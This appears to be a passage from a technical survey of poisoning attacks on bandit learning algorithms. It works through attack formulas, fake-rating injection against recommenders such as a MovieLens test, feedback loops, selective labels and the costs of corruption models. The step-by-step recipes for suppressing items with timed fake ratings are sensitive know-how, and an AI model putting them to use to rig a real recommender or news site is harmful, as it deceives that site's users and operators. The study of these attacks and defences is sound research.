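To check these results, Jun and colleagues simulated two arms with bell-curve rewards, with the worse arm as the target. For epsilon-greedy, they set the exploration probability in round t to 1/t and ran 1,000 trials of 100,000 rounds. The total change the attacker made to the rewards grew in proportion to log t, and faster when the gap was larger. More noise also increased this total, but it mattered less in longer runs, as the formula predicts.

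With the gap and the noise level both 0.1, as on the news site, epsilon-greedy pulled the target arm in 9,994 of the first 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without the attack. This is because epsilon-greedy explores the apparently worse arm about six times in 10,000 rounds, and the attack makes the target look like the better arm.

The UCB experiment consisted of 100 trials of 10 million rounds each. Under attack, UCB pulled the target arm in all but 2 rounds, compared with 156 pulls of that arm without the attack. This is far fewer non-target pulls than the 147 that the theorem's bound allows at a margin of 0.1. The confidence width is still large when the attacker makes its early changes, so it pushes the better arm's average down much further than the margin alone requires. The curves of total change to the rewards also show this, with a large jump near the beginning and slow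 growth afterwards.

The simulations use idealized conditions, with two arms, stable means and a noise level that the attacker knows exactly. They confirm the mathematics, but they don't test whether anyone could carry out such an attack on a working website.

### When the attacker does not know the algorithm

Jun and colleagues designed a separate condition for each algorithm. Liu and Shroff went back to the oracle attack, which works on any algorithm with low regret, and replaced the unknown gap with an estimate that is almost certainly too high. Whenever the algorithm pulls a non-target arm i, their attacker subtracts

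max(true average of i − average of the target + β(Nᵢ) + β(N_target), 0).

The attacker computes both averages from the true rewards. With high probability, each is off by at most its own confidence width, so the result exceeds the real gap. On the news site, the attacker subtracts about 0.72 from a typical first reward. By the hundredth showing of the first article, when the target's mean is well established, it subtracts about 0.16.

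Their theorem shows that this attack changes the rewards by a total of order log T against any algorithm whose own regret is of that order. Liu and Shroff present it as the first proof that no good bandit algorithm is immune to an attacker who sees each pull before changing the reward. But the proof is weak where it relies on the argument for constant subtractions, in which the algorithm faces an ordinary problem with fixed means. Here the subtraction shrinks from one pull to the next, and a regret guarantee for fixed means does not strictly cover that. This is a particular problem for UCB, because its bonus shrinks with each pull at nearly the same rate as the attacker's safety margin.

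Liu and Shroff tested the attack on two arms with a noise level of 0.1, running 100 trials of 100,000 rounds for each of several gaps between the arms' mean rewards. The attack made epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling pull the worse arm in nearly every round. Jun and colleagues had left Thompson sampling for future work. The total change to the rewards was larger against UCB than against the other two, which Liu and Shroff attributed to UCB's continued exploration of arms that look inferior. It was also larger than in Jun and colleagues' tailored attacks, slightly for epsilon-greedy and much more for UCB.

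Liu and Shroff's attack needs a larger total change to the rewards, partly because it calculates each change without taking earlier ones into account. Jun and colleagues' condition applies to the average of the recorded rewards, so a large early change reduces how much the attacker has to subtract later.

They also tested their overnight attack, in which the attacker alters a stored log just before the algorithm updates. Each of 1,000 trials had five arms and 1,000 logged rounds. The target arm had a mean reward of 0, and the other arms had random means between 0 and 1. Every attack succeeded. The Euclidean length of the changes was less than 10% of that of the original rewards for epsilon-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB.

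The low figure for UCB makes sense because UCB always pulls the arm with the highest total. This keeps the totals close together, so a small change to one of them can determine which arm it pulls next.

### Rewards with a floor, and attackers who can only add

The attacks described so far sometimes produce impossible rewards, such as an engagement score of −0.12. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) keeps all rewards between 0 and 1 and shows that a simpler attack works. The attacker replaces every non-target reward with 0, without computing averages or confidence widths. Against any algorithm with logarithmic regret, the expected total change to the rewards is again of the order of log T. The paper also proves that any successful attack on UCB with bounded rewards requires a total change of at least that order.

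The target's mean reward has to be well above 0. The usual UCB rule for rewards between 0 and 1 has a bonus of √(8 log t / N). With a target mean of 0.5, the algorithm would show an article with false rewards of 0 about 8 × 11.5 / 0.5² = 368 times in 100,000 rounds. With a target mean of 0.05, the same formula would give almost 37,000 times.

The attackers in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* can only add fake records, but they have the advantage of being able to add them for any arm at any time, just as someone with fake accounts can rate any item. Zeng and colleagues contrast this with the standard model, in which an attacker can change only the reward of the arm that the algorithm has just pulled.

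Their attacker waits until the algorithm has pulled a non-target arm a set number of times. It then adds just enough fake ratings of the lowest value to push the arm's average below a limit similar to the one Jun and colleagues use. They tested this on UCB with ten films and like-or-dislike ratings based on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The target was the least popular film. In runs of a million records, UCB chose the target 99.68% of the time. A version that added at most ten fake ratings at once, with pauses in between, worked equally well. When the attacker added the same number of fake ratings for each film at random times, UCB chose the target 0.02% of the time, so nearly all of the effect depended on timing.

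In one setting, an attacker should focus more on raising the target than on lowering its rivals. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng and colleagues consider an attacker who can add fake ratings only before the site goes live, and whose target has a true mean close to the lowest possible rating. Bad ratings cannot push a rival clearly below such a target, so the attacker has to raise the target's average rating first.

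Suppose the attacker lifts the target's average rating to x, and the lowest and highest ratings differ by R. Because later genuine ratings dilute the fake ones, holding the average at x until round T takes about Tx/R fake top ratings. The attacker also needs about 9σ² (K − 1) log T / x² fake bottom ratings in all to shrink each rival's UCB bonus below x. A larger x raises the first number and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest when the first is twice the second, which means two-thirds of the fake ratings go to the target.

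In their test with ten MovieLens films, the target was *Glitter*, which only 11 of 669 raters had liked. After the attack, UCB chose it in every round once the system went live. When an attack only lowered the other films' ratings, and kept them within the valid range, UCB still chose those films in nearly half of a million rounds. By the formula, the successful attack needs about 124,000 fake ratings for a million rounds, or one for every eight. That total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but a real site could hardly overlook so many fake ratings.

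### No gradient and no high dimension

Attacks on classifiers usually rely on a gradient, or on many queries in place of one. An attacker of a bandit algorithm only has to track how often each arm has been pulled and its average reward, and do one subtraction in each round where the reward must change. Rangi and colleagues' version of the attack doesn't even need the averages.

The bandit attack also does not require high dimension. In the linear example, an attacker who moved each coordinate by 0.05 could flip the label with 1,000 coordinates but not with 10. The news site has only two arms and produces one number per round. The attacker can alter a small share of the rewards there because the run is long, and 104 altered rewards determine what the algorithm does in the other 99,896 rounds.

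An adversarial example exposes an error in the trained classifier. The altered photograph still shows a panda, and a better classifier would label it as one. The bandit algorithm under the oracle attack makes no such error, because the target is the best arm given the rewards the algorithm receives. Any other algorithm with low regret would also come to favor it. An algorithm that learns better in the usual sense, by pulling inferior-looking arms less often, tends to be easier to attack because the attacker has fewer rewards to change. The weakness is therefore in the learning rule, which assumes every reward is genuine.

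Individual changes are easier to notice in the attack on the bandit algorithm than in the attack on the classifier. A 1.6% change to a pixel is hard to see, but a change of 0.2 to a reward is twice the standard deviation of the site's rewards, and an opening change of 0.72 is about seven times the standard deviation. The total change is small only because the attacker rarely changes a reward. A site that inspected individual rewards would have a fair chance of noticing the first few changes, while one that tracked only the average change per visitor would see about 0.0002.

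## The feedback loop: why a false estimate is not corrected

In statistics, a few false records usually do little lasting harm, because genuine records keep arriving and eventually outweigh them. A bandit algorithm under attack often doesn't get this correction, because it learns about an arm's reward only by pulling the arm, and it chooses which arm to pull mainly by comparing estimates. In suppression, an attacker pushes an arm's estimate so low that the algorithm stops pulling the arm, and so stops collecting the rewards that would raise the estimate again.

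### The same false records with and without the loop

Suppose the news site has shown the first article 100 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and the second article's average has settled at its true value of 0.5. An attacker now adds 55 fake records to the log, each showing a reward of 0 for the first article. Its average falls to 60/155, or about 0.387.

A learner that could see what both articles would have earned from every visitor would recover from the attack. After n more visitors, the first article's average would be about (60 + 0.6n)/(155 + n). This passes 0.5 when n reaches 175, and the learner would then go back to the better article. By that point, the site would have shown the worse article 175 times and lost about 17.5 in reward.

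UCB gets no new reward from the first article until it shows the article again. In the meantime the average stays at 0.387 and the count stays at 155. Only the bonus changes, growing with the logarithm of the round number. UCB returns to the article when

0.387 + 3 × 0.1 × √(log t / 155) = 0.5,

which gives log t of about 22 and t of about 3.4 billion. (This ignores the second article's own bonus, which is tiny by then.) With a million visitors a day, the wait would be more than nine years.

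After that, recovery is quick. A typical reward of 0.6 raises the article's average slightly and hardly shrinks its bonus, so UCB keeps showing the article to each new visitor. Its average passes 0.5 after about 175 showings. Both learners need the same 175 genuine rewards, but UCB receives the first only after 3.4 billion rounds.

Thompson sampling would take even longer. Its distribution for the first article has a standard deviation of 0.1/√155, or 0.008, so a draw above 0.5 would be 14 standard deviations above the mean, which happens less than once in 10⁴⁴ rounds.

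### When the loop breaks

The argument assumes that every reward comes from an arm the algorithm chose, but real sites may also get feedback on arms it did not choose. Suppose one visitor in 100 reaches the first article through a search engine, and the site records that visitor's score too. The 175 genuine rewards then arrive within 17,500 visits. To keep the article's average at 0.5 or below, the attacker would have to keep adding about one fake zero for every five of these rewards, so the number of fake zeros would grow in proportion to the number of visitors.

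Zeng and colleagues note that clean feedback on arms the algorithm did not choose dilutes the fake records in their fake-data attack. If the amount of such feedback grows more slowly than T, the attack stays small relative to T, but if it grows in proportion to T, the attack may have to grow in proportion too.

The argument also assumes that the algorithm chooses arms by their estimates, which epsilon-greedy does not do when it explores. With a constant exploration probability of 1%, it would show the first article to about one visitor in 200, whatever the article's average, and would collect the 175 rewards needed for recovery in about 35,000 rounds. With a probability that shrinks as 1/t, recovery would take longer than any conceivable run.

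Finally, the loop protects only estimates that are too low, since an arm that looks too good keeps collecting genuine rewards.

This asymmetry exists even without an attacker. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two arms that each return 1 or 0 with equal probability. A greedy algorithm pulls each arm once, then gives a third pull to the arm with the higher average, or to the first arm if they are tied. If the first arm starts with a 1, it gets the third pull, and its average drops to 0.75 in expectation. If both arms start with a 0, the first arm also gets the third pull, and its average rises to 0.25 in expectation. But if the first arm starts with a 0 and the second with a 1, the second arm gets the third pull, and the first arm's average stays at 0. Overall, the first arm's expected average is 0.4375, although its true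 mean is 0.5.

Nie and colleagues proved that the expected average of an arm's observed rewards is never above its true mean under greedy, epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and a refined version of UCB. In simulations with three arms, the error for the best arm kept shrinking under the UCB version but levelled off under greedy, because greedy sometimes abandons the best arm for good. The averages of inferior arms could stay too low under both.

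*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) qualifies this result, which applies to an arm and a stopping time fixed in advance. If someone stops an experiment because an arm looks good, or reports only the arm that looks best, the average can be too high instead. This does not weaken the argument about attacks, which concerns a particular arm over a run of fixed length.

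### An attack with fake records

Zeng and colleagues' fake-data attack relies on this loop. The algorithm treats a fake record like any other, so each one changes both the arm's average and its count.

Against UCB, the attacker waits until a rival arm has N records and then calculates a limit:

limit = average of the target − 2β(N_target) − 3σδ₀.

As before, 2β allows for a later fall in the target's average. The attacker chooses δ₀, which sets an extra margin. To bring the rival's average down to the limit, the attacker adds

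N × (average of the rival − limit) / (limit − lowest possible reward)

fake records with the lowest possible reward. For 100 records, an average of 0.6, a limit of 0.387 and a lowest reward of 0, this gives the 55 fake zeros of the example.

The attack relies on Zeng and colleagues' exponential suppression lemma. If an arm's average is at or below the limit, then with probability at least 1 − δ, UCB does not pull that arm again before round exp(N δ₀²), where N now includes the fake records.

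In the proof, the idle arm's average and count do not change, so its bonus of 3σ√(log t / N) is less than 3σδ₀ as long as log t is less than N δ₀². The idle arm's total therefore stays more than 2β below the target's average at the time of the attack. With high probability, the target's average never falls more than 2β below its value at that time, so the target always has the higher total.

Fake records lower the average and, by increasing N, also narrow UCB's confidence interval around it. Because N is in the exponent, adding records greatly delays UCB's return to the article. If the attacker had instead rewritten the 100 genuine rewards to average 0.387, without adding records, UCB would have returned after about 1.4 million rounds instead of 3.4 billion.

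The guarantee requires more fake zeros than the example suggests. By the time UCB has shown the first article 100 times, it has shown the second only about 16 times, so the attacker cannot yet be sure of the second article's mean. With δ = 0.05, 2β is then about 0.23, and suppressing the first article for 100,000 rounds would take about 250 fake zeros.

Suppressing a rival for a whole run of T rounds requires N to be at least (log T)/δ₀². In the MovieLens test described earlier, with δ₀ = 0.2, the attacker waited until a film had 346 records. If all nine rival films reached that number, they used 3,114 of the million records, or 0.31%. These records account for nearly all the choices that did not go to the target. UCB never chose a rival again after receiving the first fake ratings for it.

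Fake ratings added at random times failed in that test, probably because most came too late to matter. On the news site, 55 fake zeros reduce an average of 0.6 to 0.387 when added after 100 showings, but only to 0.597 when added after 10,000.

Zeng and colleagues also tested Thompson sampling on ten arms with means from 0.9 down to 0.45 and little noise. An average of fewer than 18 fake records made it choose the worst arm 99.99% of the time over a million rounds. With random timing, it chose that arm 0.01% of the time.

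Using small batches avoids a sudden burst of bad ratings, which a site might notice. The attacker pauses between batches only for as long as the partly lowered average is certain to keep the algorithm from choosing the rival. This works only if the first batch pushes the rival's total below the target's. On the news site, ten fake zeros after 100 showings would lower the average only to 0.545, which is still above 0.5. The attacker would have to start earlier or use larger batches. Mixed ratings would look more natural than a row of identical ones, but the attacker would need more of them.

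The attack also needs a gap between the target's mean and the lowest possible reward. The main theorem requires this gap to be more than 3β(1) + 3σδ₀, where β(1) is the uncertainty after a single reward. With the settings of the MovieLens test, 3β(1) alone is about 5.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, so no film could satisfy this condition. Zeng and colleagues point out that the gap is only needed when the attacker adds the records, by which time the target's average is better known. Their test must have relied on this weaker condition.

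### Classifiers that choose their own labels

Classifiers can be caught in such loops too. A bank that uses a classifier to decide on loans learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Users rarely correct a spam filter on messages it sends to the junk folder, because most never look there. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) lists credit card fraud and recommendation systems as further cases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes it as an obstacle to testing new systems as well, because the data come from the decisions the new system is supposed to improve.

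The resulting errors can last. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, 2021) describes a lender whose model wrongly rejects some good applicants. Rejected applicants produce no repayment data, so retraining does not correct the error.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs an extreme case, which can be read as a bank with two groups of applicants, one making up 90% of the total and the other 10%. Everyone in both groups would repay. The model has a single weight, between 0 and a maximum B. A positive weight raises the small group's score and lowers the large group's by the same amount, and the bank lends to anyone whose score is at least zero. If the bank saw every applicant's outcome, training would set the weight to 0, and everyone would get a loan. But if the bank starts with any positive weight, it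 lends only to the small group. All of them repay, and training on those records alone pushes the weight up to B. The bank now confidently rejects 90% of its applicants, and its records contain no evidence that they would have repaid.

This is essentially a bandit problem with context, as Wei (2020) notes in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*. Lending and refusing are the two arms, and when the bank refuses an applicant, it does not learn whether that applicant would have repaid. UCB would eventually return to the suppressed article, but the bank would never lend to the large group again, because a fixed cut-off includes no exploration. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) proves that training only on the cases an earlier cut-off accepted can lead to a worse cut-off than training on all cases, if the accepted cases make some creditworthy group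 look like a bad risk.

The bank does have some advantages. It still sees the applications of people it rejects, and it scores all applicants with the same model, so a repaid loan can raise the scores of similar applicants it rejected.

The bank can also use optimism, as UCB does. Pacchiano's method adds the current applicants to the training data as if they had repaid, retrains the model, and lends to those the retrained model accepts. A mail provider can ask some users to label a random sample of their messages, including junk. Learning is still possible when feedback is one-sided. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that any class of rules learnable in the easiest online setting with full feedback is also learnable, without randomness, when the learner sees the correct label only after predicting "yes".

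These papers study honest mistakes, but the same argument applies to attacks. An attacker who added enough false defaults to the bank's records for one group of applicants could cause the bank to reject the whole group, and the bank would then collect no repayment data that could correct the error. As with the retrained detectors in industrial plants, the outcome depends on whether a system's outputs determine which data it learns from.

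### Predictions that change what they predict

In a different kind of loop, the learner observes every label, but its predictions have affected them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a customer a high interest rate because it considers them risky, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative. Formally, deploying a model with parameters θ produces data from a distribution D(θ), and the model's performative risk is its average loss on that data.

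The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model. Perdomo and colleagues show the effect of retraining in a toy problem with two kinds of case. For the first kind, the model predicts a "yes" with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ, where ε measures how strongly the prediction shifts the outcome. For the second kind, both probabilities are mirrored around 0.5. Suppose μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. If predictions had no effect on outcomes, the best θ would be 0.2. Once that model is deployed, retraining gives θ = 0.25, then 0.2625, and eventually settles at about 0.267. The model then predicts a "yes" with probability 76.7% for the first kind of case, which matches the true probability.

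A model like this, which best fits the data it produces, is called performatively stable, but it need not be the best model available. In the toy problem its average squared error is 0.179, while θ = 0.4 gives 0.170. The θ = 0.4 model predicts 90% when the true figure is 80%, but its exaggerated predictions push the outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data do not shift too much when the model changes. Under similar conditions, the stable model is also close to the best one. When these conditions do not hold, retraining can settle on the model with the highest performative risk, as an example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows.

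In performative prediction, as in bandit problems, a learner has to try something to learn its consequences, but each trial reveals much more than in a bandit problem. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, point out that a bank with complete records from one model can calculate how any other model would have done on the same customers. It does not know how those customers would have reacted to the other model, so it needs to explore only to learn that. If predictions had no effect on outcomes, the bank could find the best model from a single deployment with enough data. The news site cannot learn whether the first article is better by showing only the second, however many times it does so.

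The two loops can occur together, since a bank's model can both change its customers' behaviour and determine whose repayments the bank sees. Valdrighi and colleagues note that most work on performative prediction assumes complete labels. Their method keeps rejected applicants in the training data and assumes the worst about them, within known bounds on their chance of repaying. In a lending simulation, its results were close to those of retraining with all labels.

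### Regret when the environment reacts

An algorithm can have low regret in a performative setting and still end up with a poor model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T converges to performative stability. As the toy problem shows, a stable model may not be the best one. Regret does not measure this difference because it compares the algorithm with alternatives on the data its own choices produced.

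Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, identified this problem for bandit algorithms. Let xₜ be the arm pulled in round t, and let the loss fₜ depend on all the pulls so far. Ordinary regret compares the algorithm's total loss with

min over y of Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y).

This is the loss in an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the algorithm's actual pulls while the algorithm secretly pulls arm y. Policy regret compares the total loss with

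min over y of Σ fₜ(y, y, …, y),

which is what would have happened if the algorithm had pulled y from the start and the opponent had reacted to that. If the opponent ignores past pulls, the two are equal.

Policy regret can also be large when ordinary regret is zero. Suppose an algorithm chooses its first arm by coin toss. The opponent then sets the loss of every arm in all later rounds to 1 if the algorithm pulled arm A, and to 0 if it pulled arm B. Later choices make no difference, so ordinary regret is always zero. But over 10,000 rounds the algorithm loses about 5,000 on average, whereas it would have lost nothing by pulling B from the start. Arora and colleagues use this construction to prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, against every such opponent.

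An algorithm can even keep its ordinary regret low by choosing badly. If the opponent responds to each pull of a certain arm by giving every arm a loss of 1 in the next round, an algorithm that pulls that arm forever has low regret, because the other arms would have done no better in those rounds. According to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent that adapts.

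The problem becomes manageable if the opponent's reaction depends only on the current pull and the previous m. Arora and colleagues have the algorithm pull the same arm for a whole batch of rounds and learn only from the batch's average loss. Earlier choices can affect at most the first m rounds of each batch, so the remaining rounds give the loss from sticking with that arm. An algorithm with ordinary regret of about √T then has policy regret of at most about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, the batches are 100 rounds long and the policy regret bound is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for ordinary regret.

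Policy regret does not help against false rewards, though. If the site calculates it from the recorded rewards, the second article appears better under the oracle attack, as it does with ordinary regret.

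## Exploration: what it costs the attacker and when it protects

Each time a bandit algorithm returns to an arm the attacker wants it to avoid, it collects a genuine reward unless the attacker changes it. The more the algorithm explores, the more rewards the attacker therefore has to change. Random exploration can also make the next pull hard for the attacker to predict, but this helps only if the attacker has to act before the pull. If a site's visitors differ enough from one another, the algorithm may get the information it needs without exploring at all.

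### One large change is enough for UCB

The attack with known means lowered the first article's reward by 0.2 about 104 times in 100,000 rounds, a total of 21. A single larger change would also work. After one showing, the first article's UCB bonus can reach at most 3σ√log T, or 1.02, during the run. If the attacker lowers the first reward from 0.6 to just below −0.52, a change of about 1.12, the article's average plus bonus stays below the second article's average of 0.5 for the rest of the run.

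If UCB shows the first article N times, the attacker has to push its average down by the gap Δ plus the bonus. Over N rewards, this costs

N × (Δ + 3σ√(log T / N)) = NΔ + 3σ√(N log T).

| Showings of the first article | Change per showing | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 2.4 |
| 25 | 0.30 | 7.6 |
| 104 | 0.20 | 20.8 |

The same formula explains why no attack on UCB can do much better. Zuo looks at the last round in which UCB pulls the target. By then the target has been pulled so often that its bonus is close to zero, so the attacker must already have lowered the other arm's average enough to offset that arm's bonus. The total change to the rewards that this requires is smallest at N = 1, but even then it grows as √log T.

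The proven minimum is much weaker than this estimate. The theorem in the 2024 version of *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* covers attacks that cost less than Δ + 0.22σ√log T − 1. For the news site, that number is negative in any realistic run, so the theorem shows how the attack cost grows but gives the site no usable minimum.

An attacker who doesn't know T cannot work out the single change in advance, so Zuo's attacker uses a margin that grows with each pull. After the N-th pull of a non-target arm, it pushes the arm's average below the target's by 3σeᴺ, plus the usual allowance for uncertainty. With this margin alone, UCB could return to the arm about 1,600 rounds after the first pull, but would stay away for more than 10⁴⁷ rounds after the second. In general, UCB pulls each non-target arm at most about ½ log log T times. Zuo simulated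 a million rounds with a gap and a noise level of 0.1, as on the news site. The total change averaged 1.3, compared with 23.6 for Jun and colleagues' attack.

This saving depends on impossible rewards such as −0.52. With rewards between 0 and 1, the minimum cost is of order log T, because UCB returns to each arm sooner. Rangi and colleagues proved that, in a long enough run, their version of UCB pulls every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it receives. Its bonus is √(8 log t / N), where N is the number of times the arm has been pulled, so an arm with fewer than log t pulls has a bonus above 2.8. An arm with many pulls has a small bonus and an average reward of at most 1, so UCB picks the rarely pulled arm instead. In 100,000 rounds, each arm gets at least 11 pulls.

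### Exploration that the attacker cannot prevent

For epsilon-greedy the minimum cost is also of order log T, because its exploratory pulls do not depend on its estimates. Zuo again considers the last round in which the algorithm chooses the target for its higher average. By then the first article has N rewards, with N of order log T, and their true average is higher than the target's by Δ. The attacker must therefore have removed about NΔ from their sum. This total is the same whether the attacker makes one large change or many small ones, because it cannot reduce N.

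With the 1/t schedule, the attack cost is of order log T for epsilon-greedy and √log T for UCB, but on the news site the cost for epsilon-greedy becomes the larger of the two only at around 10¹⁷ visitors. In 100,000 rounds, epsilon-greedy explores the first article about six times. Cancelling a gap of 0.1 each time gives a total cost of about 0.6, compared with 1.12 for UCB. If epsilon-greedy explored ten times as often, its total would be about 6.

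In 2020 Zuo suggested that UCB might be easier to exploit than algorithms that choose at random. The 2024 version shows that Thompson sampling is just as vulnerable, measured by how fast the attack cost grows. That paper's version of Thompson sampling draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√N, where N is the number of times the arm has been pulled. The chance that a draw lands x standard deviations above its mean is roughly exp(−x²/2), so the attacker has to push a rival arm about √(2 log T) standard deviations below the target for the algorithm to return to it less than once in T rounds. After one pull the standard deviation is 1, so for 100,000 rounds the required distance is about 4.8.

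With the news site's gap and noise, the attack cost for Thompson sampling was 13.0 over a million rounds, ten times that for UCB. This is mainly because the paper's version of Thompson sampling spreads its draws as if the noise were 1, whatever the actual level. When Zuo raised the noise to 2, the attack cost was lower for Thompson sampling (23.8) than for UCB (30.3).

A site could force the attacker to make larger total changes to the rewards by exploring at a constant rate. With 1% exploration, it shows each article at random to about 500 of 100,000 visitors, so the attacker must cancel the gap of 0.1 about 500 times, a total change of 50. But even without an attack, the site loses 0.1 on each of the 500 random showings of the second article, also a total of 50.

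An algorithm's regret limits how much an attacker has to change its rewards, which is why the two match. If an algorithm's regret stays below R on every two-article site with a gap of 0.1, then by the reasoning behind the oracle attack, it shows the first article at most R/0.1 times when the attacker subtracts 0.2 from each of that article's rewards. The attacker therefore changes the rewards by at most 2R in total. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, proved that a budget of twice the ordinary regret bound is enough to make regret grow in proportion to T. More exploration can therefore protect an algorithm, but it adds about as much to the algorithm's regret as to the budget an attacker needs.

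### Changing rewards before or after the pull

All these attackers see the pull before they change the reward. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, studied attackers who have to act earlier. In their corruption model, each round goes as follows:

1. The algorithm sets a probability for each arm.
2. The attacker sees these probabilities, the rewards that all arms would give in this round, and everything that happened before. It changes any rewards it likes.
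3. The algorithm draws an arm and receives that arm's reward, with any change.

The cost of a round is the largest change to any arm's reward, even if the algorithm pulls a different arm. In the attack model, by contrast, the attacker acts after seeing the pulled arm and its reward, and only the change to that reward counts toward the cost.

Suppose a news site's randomized algorithm shows the first article in 104 of 100,000 rounds, at unpredictable times. In the attack model, the attacker waits for those rounds and subtracts 0.2 from the reward in each, for a total of about 21. In the corruption model, the attacker would have to subtract 0.2 from the first article's reward in all 100,000 rounds to be sure of altering the same showings, for a total of 20,000. Changing only every tenth round would miss about nine-tenths of the showings.

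UCB does not have this protection. Its records determine its next pull, so an attacker who knows them can predict the pull and needs about 21 in either model.

Which model fits depends on the application. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of click fraud, in which a bot repeatedly makes searches that trigger an ad and never clicks on it, so that the ad looks unpopular. But a bot that sees which ad has appeared before deciding whether to click has information that the attacker in the corruption model lacks.

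### How much more damage the later attacker can do

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the damage an attacker with a total budget C can do in the two models. If the algorithm knows C, it can allow for the worst case in its estimates. The attack then adds regret of order C in the corruption model and of order K × C in the attack model, where K is the number of arms.

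The factor K comes from the attacker's ability to hide one good arm among many. Suppose one of ten arms always gives a reward of 0.1, the others give nothing, and the attacker has a budget of 20, enough to erase the good arm's reward 200 times. In the attack model, the attacker only has to do this when the algorithm pulls the good arm. If the algorithm pulls the arms in turn, all ten look identical for 2,000 rounds. The algorithm spends 1,800 of those rounds on the other arms and loses 180 in reward. In the corruption model, the attacker has to erase the good arm's reward in every round, whether or not the algorithm pulls that arm, so the budget runs out after 200 rounds and the algorithm loses 18.

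The difference is larger when the algorithm does not know C. In the corruption model, some algorithms have nearly logarithmic ordinary regret and added regret of only order C. Wang and colleagues show that no algorithm can achieve both in the attack model. An attacker with a budget of about the algorithm's ordinary regret can make it fail, so an algorithm with logarithmic regret can withstand at most a logarithmic budget.

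Their main algorithm for this case has ordinary regret of order √(KT), and an attack adds regret of order K × C². For any algorithm with ordinary regret of order √T, the added regret can't grow more slowly than C², because a budget of order √T must be able to push the regret up to order T, which is the square of √T. With a million visitors, √T is 1,000, or 0.001 per visitor.

| | Corruption model | Attack model |
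|---|---|---|
| When the attacker changes rewards | Before the pull | After the pull |
| Added regret, budget known | Order C | Order K × C |
| Added regret, budget unknown | Order C | Order K × C², with ordinary regret of order √(KT) |
| Budget that can ruin the algorithm in the row above | Order T | Order √T |

An algorithm can withstand larger unknown budgets if it is designed to have more regret when nobody attacks. Another of Wang and colleagues' algorithms has expected regret of about √(KC) × T^(2/3). With few arms, this stays below order T until the budget reaches about T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million visitors.

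Exp3 and related algorithms have an additional weakness in the attack model. They divide each reward by the probability of the pull to keep the estimates for rarely chosen arms correct on average. If an arm has a probability of 1%, its reward is multiplied by 100. An attacker who commits to a change before the draw affects that arm's estimate in only one round in 100, so a change of 0.2 shifts the estimate by 0.2 on average. But as Di and Gu (2026) explain in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, an attacker who sees the draw can wait until the rare arm is pulled. The same change then shifts its estimate by 20.

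The two models also differ for linear bandits, in which d numbers describe each arm and the mean reward is a weighted sum of them. The lowest possible added regret is of order √d × C if the attacker acts before the pull and d × C if it acts afterwards. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) derived this gap for rewards with fixed distributions. Di and Gu showed that an algorithm that knows the budget can also limit the added regret to order d × C when an opponent sets the true rewards, while keeping the best known rate for ordinary regret.

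### Attacks that never see the choice

Random choice gives the strong protection suggested by the comparison of 21 with 20,000 only if the attacker keeps changing rewards throughout the run. The attacker can do better by changing them mainly at the start, when every algorithm has to try every arm. *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Kumar and Abernethy, 2021) showed that such an attack defeats UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy without seeing which arm they pull.

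The attacker first sets the rewards of all arms to 0 for a number of rounds. Because all arms look equally bad, the algorithm keeps trying each of them and collects many zeros from the best one. The attacker then sets the target arm's reward to 1 and all other rewards to 0 in every round, until the target arm has a good record. After that, the attacker leaves the rewards unchanged.

Xu and colleagues simulated two arms with means of 0.9 and 0.8 over 50,000 rounds, with the worse arm as the target. Against UCB, the first phase lasted 34 rounds and gave each arm about 17 zeros. Their version of UCB adds a bonus of √(log T / N) to each arm's average reward, so the better arm's total was then √(10.8/17), or 0.798, just below the target's true mean of 0.8. The second phase lasted 66 rounds. If the target received all 66 ones, its average rose to 66/83, or 0.795. Genuine rewards then kept that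 average near 0.8, while the better arm's total stayed at 0.798 until UCB pulled that arm again, which it almost never did.

The same 100 rounds were enough against Thompson sampling, although it chooses at random. The attack needed 300 rounds against epsilon-greedy, which keeps exploring after the attack ends, so the early zeros have to outweigh all the genuine rewards it collects later. With a constant exploration rate ε, the number of rounds the attacker must change grows as Tε/μ, up to logarithmic factors, where μ is the target's mean. For UCB and Thompson sampling, it grows as K log T/μ². By that formula, a target mean of 0.05 instead of 0.8 would lengthen the first phase against UCB from 34 rounds to about 8,700.

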